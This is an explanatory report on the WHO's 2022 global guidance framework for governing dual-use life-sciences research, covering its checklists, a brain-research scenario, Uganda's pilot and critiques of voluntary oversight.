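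Even with a questionnaire, early review has limits. It would probably not have caught the mousepox result, which surprised the people who produced it. Reviewers also have few methods for comparing risks with benefits, as early review requires. The WHO reports on a trial in which the US National Academies and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, tested two qualitative assessment frameworks. The organisers found the frameworks useful for structured discussion of security risks, but concluded that researchers still needed frameworks for assessing benefits.

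### The missing global framework

According to the scan, earlier WHO consultations had already identified the lack of a global framework as a critical gap, so the experts were partly repeating what the WHO had heard before. At least one of them seems to have given the issue the lowest possible score.

The gap in the entry could be a missing document, which the WHO could write, or inconsistent national rules, which a document could at most help governments bring closer together.

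The 2022 Framework dealt with the first problem. The WHO calls it the first global, technical and normative framework in this area. The second problem has persisted. In September 2024, Sett still saw "little to no consensus internationally" on the right policies for dual-use risks.

### What the 2022 Framework owes to the scan

The WHO began work on the Framework before the scan came out, so the dates don't support reading it as a response to the scan. The WHO held a first meeting on the Framework's scope and terminology on 11 March 2021, following its dialogues of the previous year. Three working groups met from May to September, on values and principles, on tools and mechanisms, and on awareness and education. They presented their findings on 7 September, more than six weeks before the scan was published.

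Two more groups followed. One wrote the glossary and merged the earlier work, and the other wrote scenarios to test the draft. In May 2022, the WHO published a summary of the consultations, *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), after putting the draft online for three weeks of public comment.

The WHO says that the Framework draws directly on the five working groups. The Framework uses the scan less. Besides the statements on cloud laboratories and misinformation, it cites the scan in a list of about thirty documents for identifying or managing dual-use research, and in a box on foresight as an example of what horizon scans can do.

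The scan may have had more influence than the citations suggest. Rajatonirina and Ross, two of its four authors, also coordinated and directed the work on the Framework, and they presumably knew the results before publication. But the documents don't show that any particular recommendation came from the scan.

### What governments, institutions and funders should do

The 2022 Framework contains checklists for seven groups, and they follow a six-step approach. The WHO presents them as starting points that each user can adapt.

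A government first establishes whether it has laws or guidelines on biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and dual-use research, which body enforces them, and whether they cover private laboratories and funders as well as public ones. It also checks whether it licenses and audits laboratories, controls exports, and keeps inventories of pathogens and of dual-use research. The inventory of dual-use research is probably the hardest of these, because it depends on how such research is defined, and the WHO's definition is very broad.

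The second step is to settle values and goals. The WHO expects some values to conflict, especially security and openness. It offers no formula for resolving these conflicts, but wants governments to decide through open and accountable processes. In the third step, the government identifies everyone with a role in managing biorisks and plans how to communicate with them.

It chooses its measures only after that. They should be proportionate to the risks and can range from legislation to training and informal norms. One of the more specific questions at this step is whether people can report unsafe or unethical research confidentially, with protection for both the person who reports it and the person accused. The WHO also reminds governments that the only way to eliminate a risk entirely is not to do the work.

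The fifth step is to put the measures into effect, with money, a realistic timetable and the support of the people affected. In the sixth, the government checks whether the measures work and revises them when new data or unexpected findings come in.

A research institution starts with a particular project and checks whether it agrees with the scientists' own assessment of the risks, whether its staff are qualified, and who may have access to the work and to sensitive information. It then asks the harder questions of whether another organism or experimental design would be safer and whether the research should go ahead. Asking about safer designs puts safety by design into practice, although the WHO does not cite the scan for it.

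Funders have their own checklist. The WHO wants oversight to cover the whole life of a project, including the funding application. Work has usually not begun at that stage, so a funder is well placed to refuse the grant or make a safer design a condition of it. The US Department of Defense could have done either when it funded the synthesis of poliovirus.

### The six steps applied to brain research

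The WHO provides seven scenarios for practising these decisions, on subjects including gene therapy, DNA synthesis, gene drives and neurobiology. Neurobiology is a good test because the work may involve no pathogen, so a biosafety committee might see nothing to review.

Suppose a university team wants to develop a way to treat Parkinson's disease by adjusting activity in the parts of the brain that control movement. The same method could also be used to manipulate how people move or behave, which is the misuse the WHO fears from neuroscience in general.

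The university first has to decide who will review the project. The obvious candidate is its research ethics committee, and the WHO suggests that such committees could also oversee research with dual-use potential. But they mainly protect the patients who take part in a trial, and this project might put people at risk who never enrolled. The university would therefore have to give its committee the added task and probably some outside expertise.

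The second step raises the question of how much to publish. Patients and other researchers gain from full disclosure, while the university may want to hold back some details. It is better to agree before there are results on who will decide, because afterwards the team has a career interest in the answer. At the third step, the university consults patients, the funder, the health regulator and perhaps a journal.

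If the committee sees a moderate risk, at the fourth step it can approve the project as it stands, ask for a different design, restrict access to some of the data, or stop the work. It might prefer a treatment that works only through a device fitted by a surgeon to one that anyone could apply from outside, because the first would be harder to misuse, provided that it helps patients as much. But surgery would expose patients to other risks.

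The fifth step is to name someone to make sure the team keeps to the agreed design, and to pay for that person's time. In the sixth step, the committee reviews the project again. If the team finds that its method also changes mood, the original assessment no longer holds and the project goes back to the first step.

The checklists help the committee ask sensible questions in a logical order. They don't set a limit on acceptable risk, so two universities could follow them faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

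### Uganda's pilot

Uganda was the first country to pilot the Framework. It agreed to the pilot after a regional workshop in Nairobi in January 2023, according to WHO's *Uganda takes the lead* (2023). The pilot ran from August 2023 to July 2024 with Canadian funding, and the Office of the Prime Minister coordinated it. The organisers surveyed research organisations, partly to find out how many knew of the Framework, and then held workshops for national stakeholders, technical staff and senior officials.

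The WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024) reports four results, all of them preparations for oversight: an information paper, wider engagement, greater awareness of risk and a road map for bringing the Framework into Ugandan law and practice. In the preface, the WHO's representative in Uganda writes that the pilot revealed a clear need for policies to regulate dual-use research, and that much remains to be done. The government and the WHO ran the pilot and supplied most of the report's writers, so their praise for the pilot is weaker evidence than this admission.

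Other countries have done less. The WHO reports that participants in a later discussion among African partners called for more countries in the region to implement the Framework, but their agreed next steps were mostly to share contact details and documents. In India, 66 laboratory scientists and experts attended an online briefing on 3 December 2024, according to the WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025).

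Some laboratories have used the scan and the Framework directly. Sett recommends the Framework to virus researchers but calls it broad, and refers them to the WHO's laboratory manuals for more practical advice. According to Sett, the experts behind the scan expected risks from cloud laboratories and "synthetic genomic platforms" within five years, and from computational approaches and deep learning algorithms in about ten. The scan's list therefore included AI in some form, which makes it less likely that the experts overlooked design tools altogether. They seem to have expected the danger later than the United Nations, which was already warning about such tools in 2025.

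### Advisers, publishers and training

The WHO set up a group of 20 experts, the *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, to help countries apply the Framework. Members serve two-year terms, and the WHO lists reports of five meetings, from January 2024 to January 2025. At least four members had served on the working groups behind the Framework, so they know it well but may be less critical of it than others would be.

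Publishers are the last check on a project before its results become public. On 30 September 2025, the WHO brought together major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare methods such as author declarations. Including a preprint publisher matters because preprints appear before peer review, and a journal that later has concerns cannot withdraw them.

The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* states that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of a dual-use manuscript, and that editors' voluntary checks vary. The WHO issued it on 5 February 2026 to supplement the Framework for groups it had treated only briefly, such as laboratory leaders, companies and young people.

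In one of the answers, the WHO says that the Framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research, which aims to protect against biological attack, but that its tools apply equally well to it. The Framework does, however, name biodefence laboratories among the places where risks can arise, though it has no checklist for them. The missing checklist is a notable gap because defence ministries fund some of the research most likely to alarm other countries.

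The WHO also offers an online course in several languages. It covers how people might misuse biological research and how to assess and reduce the risks, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. The WHO estimates that only a small percentage of the millions of life scientists know about these issues and can manage them.

A course can raise awareness, but it doesn't measure whether a country's oversight works. The Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET) may help measure this. In February 2026, more than three years after the Framework, the WHO listed BRIET among the resources governments could use to strengthen their laws and guidelines, but the tool was still "forthcoming".

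### The promised review

The WHO committed to evaluating the Framework about three to five years after publication, between September 2025 and September 2027. It planned to examine evidence on managing biorisks, new scientific developments and users' experience, and to revise the Framework accordingly.

By May 2026, about eight months into that period, there was no clear public sign that the review had begun. The WHO listed no revised edition among its publications in this field that month. Neither the advisory group's published mandate nor the questions and answers of February 2026 mention the review. The WHO may have started internally, and it still has until September 2027. It would have only one completed national pilot to learn from, unless other countries have tried the Framework without publishing the results.

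### Voluntary guidance and its critics

The main criticism of the Framework is that it is voluntary, so it changes little in countries that lack oversight. A government that already has regulators and biosafety committees can use the checklists to improve them, but one with neither must first find the money and political will to set them up, which the WHO cannot require.

The WHO supplies much of the evidence for this criticism. It found few national laws or guidelines on biorisk management, and little oversight of advanced research even in countries with good biosafety rules. It also concluded that awareness among scientists grows slowly without formal rules. If so, courses and workshops will achieve less in the countries that most need them.

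Newer evidence suggests that coverage is still patchy. Sett describes an app from an international group of regulators that reviews dual-use oversight in 11 countries, all wealthy and none in Africa or Latin America. The app covers only the group's members, so other countries may have rules of their own. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also finds that national oversight systems vary in capacity. Its finding concerns the ban on biological weapons, but the same ministries and laboratories are often involved in both areas.

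The WHO argues for flexible guidance because countries differ. Some have elaborate systems and others are starting from nothing, so a single standard could be too weak for the first group and unaffordable for the second. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, as the American pathogen lists did. A country with a working ethics committee can widen that committee's remit sooner than it can set up a new agency.

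These are good reasons to let governments choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let a government have no oversight at all. An international rule could require every country to review high-risk research and let each decide how, though negotiating even that would be slow.

Funders can also make rules binding by making compliance a condition of funding. The 2024 US policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens applied to federally funded work, and Sett warned researchers abroad that they had to comply if they took American money. Such conditions can apply across borders without a treaty, but they don't cover privately funded research and last only as long as the funder's policy.

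The Framework has also come up in talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. According to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, some participants worried about duplication and cited the WHO's guidance as expertise that any new process should take into account. Negotiators could build on the guidance, but governments that dislike new obligations could also use its existence as an argument against them.

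Better information would make the dispute easier to settle. The WHO's publications describe meetings, training and Uganda's pilot, but they don't show how many countries have changed their rules because of the Framework. The advisory group's mandate allows it to advise on a reporting mechanism if the WHO asks for one.
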